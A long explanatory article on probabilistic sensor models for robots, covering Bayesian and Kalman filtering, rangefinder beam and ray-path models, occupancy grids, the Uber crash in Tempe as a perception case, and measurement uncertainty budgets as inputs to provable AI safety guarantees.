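# Explicit Probabilistic Sensor Models: Linking Measurements to the States of a World Model

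## What a sensor model is and why a safety guarantee needs one

A sensor model is a mathematical statement of how probable each possible sensor reading is in each possible state of the world. Engineers write one when a machine has to act on something it cannot observe directly, such as the distance to a wall or the position of an aircraft. Software compares the actual reading with the readings each state would tend to produce, then updates the probability of each state. The approach has roots in the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, and has been the core of a field called probabilistic robotics since the mid-1990s. Some AI safety researchers now want mathematical proofs that an AI system will stay within agreed limits. Such a proof needs a description of the world the system acts in, including the sensors that give the system its information.

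### One reading in a corridor

A robot drives down a corridor towards a wall. The state, written x, is whatever the robot's software needs to know about the world but cannot read directly, which here is the distance to the wall. In the textbook *Probabilistic robotics*, Thrun et al. (2005) define state much more broadly, as everything about the robot and its surroundings that can affect the future, but acknowledge that no realistic system can represent all of it.

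The robot carries a laser rangefinder, which times a pulse of light to the wall and back and returns a distance. That distance is the reading, z. Before the laser fires, the software holds a prior, meaning a probability for every possible distance: in this case a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on 10 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. The sensor model, or likelihood, is p(z | x), the probability of reading z if the true distance is x. For this laser, take it to be a bell curve centred on the true distance with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability of each distance once the reading is in:

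p(x | z) = p(z | x) p(x) / p(z)

The denominator is the same for every x and only scales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the laser returns 9.2 m. If the wall were really 10 m away, that reading would lie eight standard deviations out, where the likelihood is about 10⁻¹⁴ of its peak. If the wall were 9.2 m away, the reading would be just what the laser ought to return, and the prior at 9.2 m is still 73% of its own peak. So nearly all the probability moves towards the reading. When both curves are Gaussian the posterior is Gaussian too, and Särkkä and Svensson (2023), in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*, give the one-variable update in a form that fits on a few lines:

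gain = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance) = 1 / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.990

new mean = 10 + 0.990 × (9.2 − 10) ≈ 9.21 m

new variance = 1 − 1² / 1.01 ≈ 0.0099, a standard deviation of about 0.0995 m

The posterior mean is close to the reading because the prior was vague. If the prior had the same standard deviation as the laser, 0.1 m, the posterior mean would have been halfway between the prior mean and the reading, at 9.6 m. The last formula does not include the reading, so the software would have reported the same uncertainty of 0.0995 m if the laser had returned 3 m.

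### The Bayesian filter

A real robot takes many readings and moves between them. It could in principle apply Bayes' rule to its whole history each time, but the computation would grow with every new reading. The Bayesian filter avoids this by carrying forward only the latest posterior and repeating two steps. The prediction step pushes the old posterior through a motion model, p(xₖ | xₖ₋₁), which gives the probability of each next state from each present one:

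p(xₖ | z₁…zₖ₋₁) = ∫ p(xₖ | xₖ₋₁) p(xₖ₋₁ | z₁…zₖ₋₁) dxₖ₋₁

The update step is Bayes' rule again, with that prediction as the prior:

p(xₖ | z₁…zₖ) = p(zₖ | xₖ) p(xₖ | z₁…zₖ₋₁) / Zₖ

where Zₖ is the scaling constant. Let the corridor robot drive 1 m forward on wheels that slip a little, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The prediction step moves the mean from 9.21 m to 8.21 m and adds the two variances, so the standard deviation grows from 0.10 m to 0.22 m. A second reading, of 8.3 m, then pulls the mean to 8.28 m and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.09 m. Moving costs the robot information and sensing restores it.

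The Kalman filter carries out both steps exactly if the motion and the sensor are linear and the noise is Gaussian. It stores only a mean and a covariance (the many-variable version of a variance) and uses only a few matrix multiplications. The particle filter requires neither linearity nor Gaussian noise. It keeps a large set of guesses at the state, moves each guess according to the motion model with some random disturbance, weights each one by the likelihood of the actual reading if that guess were true, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. More guesses improve accuracy but take more computing.

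The state need not be a distance. In an example from Thrun et al., a robot uses a camera to tell whether a door is open or closed. The camera outputs "open" with probability 0.6 when the door is open and 0.2 when it is closed, and the robot initially considers both states equally likely. One "open" output raises the probability that the door is open to 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75. The robot then pushes, which opens a closed door with probability 0.8, so the prediction step raises the probability to 0.95. A second "open" output raises it to 0.983. Thrun et al. warn against treating this as certainty, since nobody would board a plane whose autopilot estimated the probability of not crashing at 0.983.

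Writing the likelihood as p(z | x) assumes that, once the state is given, past readings provide no further information about the present one. Thrun et al. list ways this assumption fails in practice, including people walking past the robot, errors in its map, and approximations in the filter. They also report that filters tolerate such failures surprisingly well, which is reassuring for a museum guide robot but less so when we need to bound the probability of a collision.

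### How a classifier differs

Many modern machines instead feed their sensor data to a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to assign each reading a label such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". A classifier is one kind of inverse sensor model, a rule that maps a reading z to a state x. Any probability it attaches to a label depends on both how the sensor behaves and how common each state was in the training data, whereas a likelihood keeps the two separate.

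If half the doors in a building are open, an "open" output implies a 75% chance that the door is open. If the robot moves to a building where only one door in ten is open, the same output implies a chance of 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. The camera's sensor model still holds in the second building, and only the prior needs replacing. A classifier that had learned to output 75% in the first building would still output 75% in the second, instead of 25%.

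Developers measure a classifier's error rate on a test set, and the result applies only to data that resemble that set. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper on provable safety, makes the same point about testing in general. If an automated car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, that suggests a low failure rate in the same conditions. The estimate may not hold if human drivers then learn that they can be more aggressive around automated cars.

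Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) make a sharper version of this complaint in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they describe a neural-network classifier as very sophisticated curve fitting. The world causes the sensor readings, and a classifier tries to infer the causes from the readings, although many different scenes can cause the same reading. They propose instead to keep a model of the world, use it to predict what the sensors should return next, and treat a large prediction error as a sign that either the sensing has gone wrong or the world has changed. The paper contains no mathematics or experiments, so it does not establish how much safer such a system would be. Classifiers have improved a good deal since 2020, but a lower error rate on a test set still does not make their labels a description of how the world produces readings.

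Like a classifier, a sensor model comes from data. Somebody measured the 0.1 m figure on particular walls in particular light. The sensor model's advantage is that a person can check it with a tape measure, without using the robot's software.

### The crash in Tempe

A crash in Arizona shows what can happen when the labels a system gives to objects determine its estimate of their state. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's own automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The system recorded no sensor failure. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 350 feet (107 m). The table shows what followed.

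| Seconds before impact | Label | Path the software predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar, a scanning laser) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
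| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted each object's path from a goal typical of its label and from its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, would normally have the goal of following that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever the woman's label changed, the software discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. Her successive positions would have shown, under any label, that she was walking steadily across the road.

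Even 2.6 seconds before impact, when the label changed to "bicycle", a correct prediction would have left just enough room to stop. The car was still about 48 m away. The system limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, and at those limits a car needs roughly 42 m to stop from 44 mph.

A Bayesian filter would include the woman's position, velocity, and object type in its state. It would treat a changed label as another noisy reading, which would shift the probabilities of "vehicle" and "bicycle" but leave the estimates of her position and velocity intact. Jha and colleagues interpret the crash in much the same way, saying that the tracker kept a poor model of the world and did not use that model's earlier state when new data arrived.

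The crash does not prove that a better sensor model would have saved her. The NTSB also attributes the failed prediction to the system never identifying her as a pedestrian and being unable to assign anybody the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* had already noted the second problem. A filter whose motion model allowed no such crossing might have failed too. Other causes were unrelated to perception. By design, the software held back hard braking for one second after it recognised an emergency. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking during automated driving. The operator, who was supposed to take over, was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB criticised the company's safety culture at length.

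Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. When the company replayed the crash in simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But that version also recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 m away and allowed for jaywalking, so the simulation cannot isolate the effect of keeping the earlier positions.

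### What a proof needs from a sensor

Testing finds failures like these one at a time, often after they have caused damage. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an alternative, guaranteed safe AI, which aims to provide a quantitative safety guarantee in advance. It has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks the system against the specification relative to the world model, and produces a proof that the system meets it or at least a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

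This definition already includes a sensor model. In the formal version, the world model takes a state and an action and returns probabilities for the next state and for the observation that the system receives. It may return a set of candidate distributions where the designers cannot justify a single one. The AI system is a rule that maps past observations and actions to the next action, without the true state as an input. Proving anything about what the system will do in a given state therefore requires knowing how likely each observation is in that state, which is p(z | x).

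Suppose an engineer proves that the corridor robot will stop short of the wall if the wall is at least 2 m away when the brakes come on. Even if the proof is flawless, the robot can only determine whether the wall is that far away from sensor readings. Dalrymple and colleagues accept the need for data even for the most ambitious world model they consider, one that engineers derive from the laws of physics. They note that whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone, so those facts have to come from data.

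Readings alone are not enough, because the inference is only as good as the likelihood behind it. Under the first posterior, with its mean of 9.21 m and standard deviation of 0.0995 m, the probability that the wall is less than 2 m away is a decimal point followed by more than a thousand zeros. That number follows correctly from the sensor model, but nobody should believe it, because the model assumes that the laser errs only by a little Gaussian noise. In a real corridor, the beam might have passed straight through a glass door at 1.8 m. Practical rangefinder models add terms for readings that miss the nearest obstacle, and the probability of a collision then depends almost entirely on how well somebody has measured those terms.

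Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to include such doubts in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that is provably safe over n steps in the model is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each firing of a laser is one step and it fires ten times a second, an hour contains 36,000 steps. With ε at one in a million, the probability that the system stays safe for that hour is at least about 96.5%. The verifier can compute this bound only if it is given ε.

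Learned world models have advanced quickly but do not obviously fill the gap. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that they predict well but usually leave what a safety argument depends on, such as uncertainty bounds and operating limits, outside the model. This is an argument from the field of safety assurance, not a measurement, but it matches the difficulty in the corridor, where a good forecast of the next reading does not limit how wrong that forecast can be.

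Sensors should be relatively easy to model because they are engineered devices that people can test in a laboratory. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling them far more rigorously than, say, human behaviour. Other researchers doubt that guarantees about physical systems are attainable at all. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can validate a sensor model independently of the system that relies on it and, if so, whether that validation could support a safety guarantee.

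## Writing a sensor model for a rangefinder

So far, the corridor robot's sensor model allows for only a little Gaussian noise around the true distance. With a real rangefinder, a person can also walk into the beam, the pulse can fail to come back, and the device occasionally returns an unexplained reading. The usual way to include all these errors is the beam model from the textbook by Thrun et al. For example, *Stochastic Motion Planning under Partial Observability for Mobile Robots* (Sun, Schlotfeldt et al., 2020) uses it to steer a wheeled robot whose position is uncertain.

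### Four causes of a reading

The beam model assumes that the robot has a map. For any position on the map, software can trace the beam to the first mapped object and compute the reading a perfect laser would return. In the corridor, that reading is x, the distance to the wall. The actual reading z has one of four causes, each with its own density and weight.

| Cause | Density of the reading z | Weight |
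|---|---|---|
| The beam hits the wall | bell curve centred on x, standard deviation σ | 0.8 |
| The beam hits something that is not on the map | η λ e^(−λz) from 0 to x, zero beyond x | 0.1 |
| No pulse comes back | all the probability sits on the maximum range, z_max | 0.05 |
| Nobody can explain the reading | 1 / z_max everywhere from 0 to z_max | 0.05 |

The second density falls with distance because a nearby object hides whatever stands behind it. The factor η = 1 / (1 − e^(−λx)) compensates for cutting the curve off at the wall, so that the density still adds up to one. The sensor model is the weighted sum:

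p(z | x) = 0.8 p_hit + 0.1 p_unmapped + 0.05 p_max + 0.05 p_random

Suppose the wall is 10 m away, with σ = 0.1 m, λ = 0.1 per metre and z_max = 50 m. For a reading of 10 m, the wall contributes 0.8 × 3.99 = 3.19 per metre, unmapped objects 0.006 and random readings 0.001, for a total of about 3.2 per metre. For a reading of 4 m, the wall contributes almost nothing, unmapped objects 0.0106 and random readings 0.001, for a total of about 0.012 per metre. These are densities, so they can exceed one. Multiplying the density by the width of a narrow band gives the probability that the reading falls in that band, which is about 3.2% for a 1 cm band around 10 m and about 0.012% for a 1 cm band around 4 m.

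A reading changes the robot's belief according to how the reading's density varies with the possible wall distance. A reading of 10 m has density 3.2 if the wall is at 10 m, but only 0.001 if the wall is at 9 m, because the beam would have had to pass through the wall. The reading therefore favours 10 m over 9 m by more than 3,000 to 1.

A reading of 4 m has density 3.2 if the wall is at 4 m and 0.012 if it is at 10 m, so it is about 280 times more likely with the nearer wall. But the robot's prior put the wall at 10 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, which makes a wall at 4 m about 66 million times less likely than one at 10 m. After the reading, the probability that the wall is near 4 m is only about one in two million. The purely Gaussian model would have moved the estimate to 4.06 m, with a standard deviation of 10 cm.

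This tolerance has limits. If a person stands still 4 m ahead of a stationary robot for four consecutive readings, the estimated probability of a wall at 4 m rises to about 82%, because the calculation treats the readings as independent even though the same person caused all four. Treating neighbouring beams as independent makes the estimate overconfident in the same way. The robot must also avoid hitting the person, but a state that contains only the distance to the wall cannot represent them.

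A maximum-range reading has probability 0.05 wherever the wall is, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule and changes nothing.

The small weights matter most when estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose that before the measurement, every wall distance up to 50 m is equally likely, and the laser then returns 9.2 m. Under the Gaussian model, it is again practically impossible that the wall is less than 2 m away. Under the beam model, the probability is about 0.2%, all of it from the random term, and doubling that term's weight from 0.05 to 0.1 roughly doubles the probability.

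### Deriving the unmapped-object term

The exponential curve for unmapped objects looks like a convenient guess. De Laet, De Schutter and Bruyninckx (2014), in *A Rigorously Bayesian Beam Model and an Adaptive Full Scan Model*, replaced it with a curve that they derived from assumptions about the objects themselves. They drew a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and then averaged over everything in it that the robot does not need to know. The derivation runs as follows:

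1. The number n of unmapped objects along the beam has probability (1 − p)pⁿ, so a few objects are likelier than many. The parameter p is the probability that there is at least one.
2. Each object is equally likely to be anywhere between the sensor and its maximum range, independently of the others. It therefore stands in front of the wall with probability u = x / z_max.
3. Summing over n, the number k of objects in front of the wall has probability (1 − p′)p′ᵏ, where p′ = up / (1 − (1 − u)p). So p′ is the probability that something blocks the view of the wall.
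4. The laser returns the distance to the nearest of these objects. Averaging over k gives the new density, for z up to x:

p_unmapped(z | x) = (1 / x) (1 − p′) / [1 − p′(x − z) / x]²

The only approximation is to ignore the Gaussian noise on readings from unmapped objects. This causes a sudden drop in the density at the wall. The older model has the same drop, which its originators had not explained.

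In the older model, an engineer sets the weight of the unmapped-object term and its rate of decay separately. In the newer model, p′ determines both, which leaves four parameters instead of five: σ, p′, and the weights of maximum-range and random readings. De Laet and colleagues attribute the older model's exponential to the unstated assumption that the beam is equally likely to hit something in every metre it travels, which puts no limit on the number of objects.

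In the corridor, with the wall at 10 m, the two versions nearly agree. To match the weight of 0.1, p′ must be 0.11, which means a 38% chance of at least one unmapped object somewhere in the laser's 50 m range. The density at 4 m is then 0.0112 per metre, against 0.0116 in the older model. With the wall at 20 m, there is more room for somebody to stand in the way, so p′ rises to 0.20. The density at 4 m stays at 0.0112, which is correct because a person 4 m away reflects the beam in the same way whatever is behind them. In the older model, with its weight fixed at 0.1, the density at 4 m falls to 0.0088. A robot using that model would treat a passer-by at 4 m as mild evidence, by a factor of 1.3, that the wall is at 10 m rather than 20 m.

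Because readings are not labelled with their causes, De Laet and colleagues fitted the model using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current parameters and Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each of the four causes produced each reading. The second sets each cause's weight to its average probability across all the readings, and σ to the spread of the readings around the expected distance, counting each reading in proportion to its probability of being a hit.

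They ran this for 30 rounds on two sets of data. The first was the textbook's own, 10,000 laser readings from a robot driving through an office. For the second, they mounted a laser scanner on an industrial robot arm that picked up and put down objects while between one and eight people walked around it. They measured the mismatch between model and data by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. In the office, the divergence was 0.48 for the new model and 0.65 for the old one. Around the arm, it was 1.79 and 1.97, a much smaller gain in proportion. A second fitting method, which puts priors on the parameters, reduced the new model's divergence to 1.52, but it also let the centre of the bell curve move, so this result is less directly comparable with the others.

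Both models were tested on the readings used to fit their parameters, so these numbers measure how well each curve fits those readings, not how well it predicts new ones. The new model still did better with one fewer parameter, so extra flexibility cannot explain the gain.

### Endpoint and ray-path models

The beam model takes a lot of computation because a particle filter must trace every beam through the map for every guess at the state. Nav2's *Configuring AMCL* lists default settings for a widely used open-source robot navigation program that allow up to 60 beams and 2,000 guesses, or 120,000 traces for each scan.

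Those same defaults avoid that computation by selecting an endpoint model, also called a likelihood field. The software calculates in advance the distance from every point in the map to the nearest mapped obstacle. It then looks up the point where each beam ended and gives a high score if that point is near an obstacle. The score doesn't depend on anything the beam passed along the way.

Schaefer, Luft and Burgard (2017), in *An Analytical Lidar Sensor Model Based on Ray Path Information*, give the example of a beam that crosses two treetops and meets a building whose near wall is about 40 m away and whose far side is about 50 m away. The endpoint model assigns a high likelihood to a reading of 50 m, although the beam would have had to pass through the near wall first.

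Ray-path models account for the space a beam passes through as well as the point where it ends. The simplest, the reflection model, divides space into cells and counts how many beams each cell i reflected (Hᵢ) and how many passed through it (Mᵢ). The cell's reflection probability is qᵢ = Hᵢ / (Hᵢ + Mᵢ), and the probability that a new beam ends in cell k is qₖ times the product of (1 − qᵢ) over the cells it crossed before reaching k. This suits hedges and treetops, where a beam may hit a leaf on one scan and miss it on the next. But the model ignores how far each beam travelled inside a cell, so a beam that clipped a corner counts as much as one that went right across.

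Schaefer and colleagues corrected this by giving each cell a decay rate, λᵢ, equal to the number of reflections in the cell divided by the total distance beams travelled inside it. The density of a reading from a beam that ends in cell k is then λₖ times the product of e^(−λᵢdᵢ) over the cells the beam crosses, where dᵢ is the distance it travels in cell i. Unlike the beam model, their model leaves out Gaussian noise and false returns.

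They tested all three models on an off-road robot by running particle filters that differed only in the sensor model. The table gives the average position error in centimetres. For the second row, they replaced 10% of the readings with the sensor's minimum range to imitate a fault.

| Place | Endpoint | Reflection | Decay-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 28.0 | 28.4 | 23.0 |
| Campus with simulated faults | 36.6 | 28.4 | 25.2 |
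| Forest | 41.7 | 35.2 | 33.1 |
| Park | 12.4 | 8.9 | 8.8 |

The endpoint model did about as well as the reflection model among buildings but worse among trees. Its error grew by 31% when readings failed.

NVIDIA's *AMCL Tuning* lists the changes the company made to the default settings to help its robot find its position. The company replaced the endpoint model with the beam model, halved σ to 0.1 m, increased the number of beams from 60 to 360, and gave random readings a weight of 0.4. A healthy laser doesn't return random distances 40% of the time, so this weight is a tuning parameter that makes the model's conclusions less confident. An engineer who needs the real rate of random readings for a safety argument can't use it.

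### Inverse models and occupancy grids

A robot uses all these models to estimate where it is on a map. If it has no map, the state it has to estimate is the map itself. The map is usually represented as an occupancy grid, which divides space into cells that are each either occupied or free. Moravec proposed such grids in the 1980s, in *Sensor Fusion in Certainty Grids for Mobile Robots*, to replace hard-edged shapes such as polygons. A grid of 100 by 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible maps, far too many to score one by one, so the standard method estimates each cell separately.

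For a rangefinder, an inverse sensor model can return the probability that a given grid cell is occupied, based on the measured distance. *Occupancy Grids* (Alberto Elfes, 2013, first presented in 1990) derives the ideal case. If a perfect sensor returns a distance r, the cell at r is occupied with probability 1, the cells in front of it with probability 0, and the cells behind it with probability 1/2, because the beam never reached them. For a noisy sensor, the same derivation gives a smoother version of this profile.

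Combining readings is then very cheap. The software stores each cell's log-odds, l = ln(p / (1 − p)), and for each new reading computes

l_new = l_old + l_reading − l_prior

With a prior of 0.5, the last term is zero. A reading that gives a cell a probability of 0.7 adds ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. Two such readings add up to 1.69, which converts back to a probability of about 0.84. The method needs one addition per cell, which made it practical on the computers of the 1980s.

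It also makes a map slow to change. If a parked trolley has produced 100 readings of 0.7 in a cell, the robot needs 100 readings of 0.3 to bring the cell back to 0.5 after the trolley is gone. Programs therefore cap the log-odds, but the problem persists. The navigation system in *Memory-Aware Multi-Sensor Perception for Efficient and Safe Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) still needs a separate step to clear the cells that a moving obstacle has left, which would otherwise block usable paths.

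### Why separate cells contradict each other

In *Learning Occupancy Grid Maps with Forward Sensor Models*, Thrun (2003) argued that estimating each grid cell separately can produce contradictory maps even if the sensor has no noise. The problem is clearest with sonar, because it sends out a wide cone of sound and returns only the distance to whatever reflected it.

Two neighbouring cells, A and B, are 2 m from the robot and inside the sonar's cone. The sonar returns 2 m, and the inverse model raises the occupancy probability of both cells to 0.7. The robot then moves and takes a second reading whose cone covers B but not A, and the sound travels through B to a wall far behind it. If the inverse model assigns 0.3 to free space, B returns to 0.5, the same value as a cell that no sensor has reached, while A stays at 0.7.

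Yet the two readings together determine which of the cells is occupied. Of the four possible arrangements of A and B, the first reading rules out the one with both empty, since something reflected the sound, and the second rules out the two with B occupied. That leaves A occupied and B free. The inverse model missed this because it treated the first reading as evidence about every cell on the arc, when the reading implied only that at least one of them was occupied.

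A forward model avoids the contradiction because it scores whole maps, according to how probable each reading would be if the map were true. A map with A occupied and B free explains both readings perfectly. Thrun's algorithm searches for the map that makes all the readings most probable, again by expectation-maximisation, with the unknown cause of each reading as the missing information. The drawback is that the robot has to collect its data before it can compute the map.

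*Confidence-aware Occupancy Grid Mapping* (Agha-mohammadi, 2016) proposed a version that works while the robot moves. For each reading, it uses a forward model to compute the probability that each cell in the cone caused the reading, then uses these probabilities to update the cells. It also stores a variance for each cell, so that a route planner can distinguish a well-measured 0.5 from an unobserved cell. The update considers the cells in a cone jointly but still stores each cell separately, so it relaxes the independence assumption without removing it.

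This problem is much smaller for laser beams, which are so narrow and accurate that there is hardly any doubt about which cell reflected them. Luft, Schaefer and colleagues (2017), in *Closed-Form Full Map Posteriors for Robot Localization with Lidar Sensors*, make this precise for the reflection and decay-rate models, in which the likelihood of a beam is a product with one factor for each cell it enters. Cells that are independent before the reading therefore remain independent after it, and the software can compute the exact posterior for each cell from the same two totals it already keeps. This result assumes that the laser's range has no noise.

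### Moravec's sonar robots

Work at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990 showed how much the choice of sensor model can matter. *Learning Sensor Models for Evidence Grids* (Moravec and Blackwell, 1991) describes robots that carried a ring of 24 sonar sensors. The first inverse model was a hand-made formula based on the sensor's technical specifications. It worked very well in a cluttered laboratory, and small changes to the formula hardly affected the maps. Earlier programs that used cameras had completed a similar obstacle course about three times in four, whereas the sonar grid almost never failed.

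Then they drove a robot down a smooth-walled corridor 4 feet (1.2 m) wide. Sound that strikes smooth painted wallboard at a shallow angle bounces away like light off a mirror and returns only after hitting something else. This made about seven in eight readings too long. The inverse model marked the cells in front of each reading as free, so the walls were erased and reflections of the door frames appeared behind them.

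Moravec and Blackwell first tried taking many readings at known positions in known surroundings and counting how often each cell was occupied for each reading. This needed a huge number of readings and gave blurred results. They then tried a formula with nine parameters, such as the width of the sonar beam and how fast the range error grew with distance. Over several weeks of computing, a program adjusted the parameters to make the map from one corridor run match a map the researchers had drawn by hand.

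Carnegie Mellon University's *Learning Grid Sensor Models* scores maps in bits. The correct map scored 578, a blank one 0, and a confident but wrong one below 0. The original model scored far below 0, and the best learned model reached 424 on the same 648 readings it had learned from. The paper also shows the trained model producing a usable map from a longer run, but gives no score for that map. When the researchers applied the corridor model to simulated laboratory data, it produced a cautious map with fewer false objects, but left places far from the robot's path at probabilities close to 0.5.

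The repair therefore worked, but the learned formula reflected properties of the corridor as well as the sonar. A forward model only partly removes this difficulty. In the beam model, only the random term can account for a reading from beyond the wall, so its weight would have to rise from 0.05 to about 0.9 in that corridor. De Laet and colleagues note that a highly accurate model would include the curvature and absorption of each surface. Because nobody can estimate these reliably in an ordinary building, most models include only geometry, and the weights end up including the effects of the surfaces.

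### Choosing a model

When a vehicle builds a map with a laser scanner as it drives, the inverse model is a sensible way to save computation. Agha-mohammadi accepts it for lidar, and *Robotic Mapping with Polygonal Random Fields* (2012) notes that a laser's many accurate readings soon outweigh the false assumption that cells are independent. *D-BDM* (2026), a recent mapping method, uses no probabilities and marks a cell as occupied as soon as a laser point falls in it. For sonar or stereo cameras, whose readings are noisier or cover many cells at once, a forward model is worth the extra computation.

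For finding a position on a known map, the endpoint model is a forward model that is often good enough among flat walls when computing time is short. A ray-path model, also a forward model, is a better choice where there is vegetation, see-through structures or frequent sensor faults. For depth images, software can also render a whole guessed scene and compare it with the data. One robot may well need both forward and inverse models. The exploration system in *Asymptotically-Bounded 3D Frontier Exploration enhanced with Bayesian Information Gain* (2026) updates its map with an inverse model and predicts sensor readings with a forward model, which helps it find the edges of the space it has explored.

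A safety proof needs p(z | x) itself, which limits the choice of model. An inverse model does not provide it, and the endpoint model provides only a heuristic score, which Schaefer and colleagues had to rescale before they could compare it with the other models. The beam model does provide it, and each of its parameters represents a measurable physical quantity, such as how often the laser gets no pulse back.

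## Measuring a sensor's errors independently of the system that uses it

For independent validation, a laboratory places the sensor in front of a target whose distance it knows from a more accurate instrument, records many readings, and publishes the distribution of the errors. The more accurate instrument is traceable, meaning that an unbroken chain of comparisons links it to a national standard of length. The procedure doesn't use the robot's map, its filter or any AI system, so a fault in any of them can't distort the result. The way De Laet and colleagues fitted the beam model would not be enough for a safety argument, because any error in the expected distances would have been included in the fitted σ.

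### The three claims inside a likelihood

A likelihood combines claims about the device, about how the signal travels, and about what is in the scene. Let s be the light that arrives at the laser's detector, and let o be everything in the scene apart from the distance x, such as the wall's paint, smoke in the air and people in the way. The likelihood is an average over both:

p(z | x) = ∫∫ p(z | s) p(s | x, o) p(o | x) ds do

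The factor p(z | s) describes how the device turns incoming light into a number. The factor p(s | x, o) describes how light travels and reflects, including the effects of fog and shiny surfaces. The factor p(o | x) gives the probability of each arrangement of objects, surfaces and air.

A laboratory can measure p(z | s) almost completely because it controls the light that enters the sensor. It can measure p(s | x, o) only for the fogs and surfaces that it can reproduce or wait for. It can hardly measure p(o | x), because how often a glass door stands in front of a wall depends on the buildings where the robot will work.

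In the beam model, σ depends mostly on the device, the weight on lost pulses depends mostly on how light travels, and the weight on unmapped objects depends on the scene.

### An uncertainty budget for the corridor laser

Metrology, the science of measurement, has common rules for reporting errors, set out in the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement. Its main text, *Evaluation of measurement data* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2008), distinguishes two ways of evaluating an uncertainty. Type A evaluation applies statistics to repeated observations, while Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a calibration certificate or known physical limits. Both produce a standard deviation, called a standard uncertainty.

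When an engineer knows only that an error lies within ±a, the usual choice is to treat every value in that interval as equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of a/√3. An uncertainty budget is a table that lists the contribution of each error source to the total uncertainty. If the contributions are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares.

The following error budget uses illustrative numbers for one reading from the corridor laser. The laboratory takes repeated readings of a board 10 m away, then varies the board, the temperature and the angle.

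| Source of error | Type | Finding | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter between repeated readings | A | standard deviation of 0.030 m | 0.030 m |
| Colour and finish of the wall | B | shifts the average by up to ±0.15 m | 0.087 m |
| Temperature | B | shifts the average by up to ±0.05 m | 0.029 m |
| Angle between beam and wall | B | shifts the average by up to ±0.04 m | 0.023 m |
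| Reference distance | B | 0.002 m on the certificate | 0.002 m |
| Combined | | | 0.099 m |

The total agrees with the 0.1 m that the corridor robot's sensor model assumes, and the wall's colour and finish account for about three quarters of the variance. A laboratory that tested only one board would have reported 0.048 m. *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2020), the GUM's later part on developing measurement models, republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), warns that leaving out an effect can make the uncertainty unrealistically small. It also rejects widening the uncertainty instead of correcting a known error. If readings from black walls are always 12 cm too long and the robot has identified the wall as black, the software should subtract 12 cm.

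The same guide describes measurements with observation equations, which are likelihoods under another name. For the laser, reading number i is

zᵢ = x + w + eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the scatter, which varies between readings and has a standard deviation of 0.030 m. The term w is the sum of the other errors, which stay the same while the robot looks at one wall, and has a standard deviation of 0.094 m. Averaging 100 readings reduces the scatter to 0.003 m but does not reduce w, so the average still has an uncertainty of 0.094 m. Software that treated the combined 0.099 m as independent noise in each reading would report an uncertainty of 0.0099 m, which is nearly ten times too small.

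Real instruments can also give readings that aren't independent. In one of OIML's examples, a thermocouple measures the temperature of a thermal bath once a minute for 100 minutes. If the readings were independent, the uncertainty of their mean would be 0.0003 °C. Because neighbouring readings are correlated, the correct value is 0.001 °C, about three times as large.

### Cameras and EMVA 1288

A camera test controls the light itself. The European Machine Vision Association, or EMVA, publishes a standard called EMVA 1288, and its linear version applies to cameras whose output rises in proportion to the light they receive. The test compares the variance of a pixel's output with its mean:

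1. The number of photons that reach a pixel during an exposure varies at random, with a variance equal to its mean, μₚ.
2. Each photon frees an electron with probability η, the quantum efficiency. The number of electrons therefore also has a variance equal to its mean, μₑ = ημₚ.
3. The electronics multiply the electrons by a gain K. Light therefore raises the mean output by Kμₑ and its variance by K²μₑ.
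4. Dividing the second quantity by the first leaves K, so the variance is a straight line when plotted against the mean:

σ² = σ²_dark + K (μ − μ_dark)

This plot is called the photon transfer curve. Its slope is the gain, in output units per electron, so the laboratory can measure the gain without counting electrons. Suppose a pixel's variance is 2 in darkness and 102 when its mean is 1,000 units above the dark level. The gain is (102 − 2) / 1,000 = 0.1 units per electron, so the 1,000 units came from 10,000 electrons. If a calibrated light meter shows that 20,000 photons reached the pixel, the quantum efficiency is 50%.

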